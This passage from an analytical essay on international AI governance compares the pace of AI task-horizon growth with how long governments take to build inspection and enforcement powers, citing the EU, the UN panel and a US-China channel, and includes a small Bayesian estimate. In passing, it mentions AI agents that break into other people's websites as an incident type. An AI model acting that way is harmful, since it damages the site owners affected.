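| Time governments take | Growth in the horizon, doubling every 4 months | Growth in the horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | About 3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | About 35 times |
| 6 years | About 262,000 times | About 1,250 times |

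After six years, a model that begins with one-hour tasks would be able to do tasks that take a person about seven months of full-time work at the slower rate, or about 130 years at the faster rate.

The second result is a good reason to treat this as an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has a set of 130-year tasks to test a model on, and the trend may not continue for 18 doublings. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow it, while AI systems that help design their successors could speed it up. The measured tasks also come largely from software and related technical work, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model does other things. The six-year figure comes from a single nuclear reform, which could easily have taken more or less time.

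Some parts of inspection, such as counting chips, are no harder when models can work alone for a month rather than an hour. Definitions are more likely to go out of date. A list of reportable incidents written for chatbots in 2023 might have concentrated on dangerous answers to users and omitted agents that break into other people's websites. Officials who spend six years working on one kind of incident may have the wrong expertise when inspectors arrive.

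AI bodies can move faster too. The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version six months after the Bletchley summit. The UN panel released its first assessment within eleven months of the resolution that created it. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel, and their leaders met again on the subject less than two months later. Governments have also created intrusive bodies quickly after a shock, as when the Security Council sent weapons inspectors to Iraq within months in 1991.

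So far, however, AI governance has moved quickly mainly on tasks that require little of anyone. It took more than five years from the original proposal, and about three from the Parliament's vote, for the European Commission to gain its power over models. Two rival states would have to negotiate an equivalent power without the EU's parliament, courts and established way of making binding law.

Progress can also be compared roughly with the UN Advisory Body's timetable, which allowed 36 months for verification and enforcement. That period ends in December 2026 if counted from the body's interim report. International scientific assessment exists, but there is no compulsory international verification. This is not quite a missed deadline, because the body later declined to recommend an agency with such powers.

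### How much three years can show

None of the five international arrangements has gained a power to require anything. That counts against the gradual-growth view, but only slightly. Suppose its supporters would have given each arrangement a 10 percent chance of gaining some compulsory power by now, while sceptics would have given each a 2 percent chance. The chance that all five would still have none is

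- 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, if the supporters are right
- 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, if the sceptics are right

Someone who began evenly divided between the two views would now lean towards the sceptics by about 60 to 40. This overstates the evidence, because the same few governments dominate most of the arrangements and their refusals have common causes. If the five arrangements count as only one observation, the balance is about 52 to 48. The US-China channel is only a few months old and adds almost no evidence.

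Some sceptics think modest bodies make no difference to inspection, and others think they hinder it. There is little sign yet that they hinder it. Trump has said that regulation would stifle the technology, and Bessent has stressed that the two countries' interests differ. Neither argument relies on the channel or the UN panel already being enough. Demand for stronger measures has also continued. After the Shenzhen summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA.

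France, Germany and Italy came closest to attempting a substitution when they proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties. The proposal failed, but none of the three could block a European Union law alone. The United States and China can each block an agreement between them, so a similar proposal from either would be much harder to overcome.
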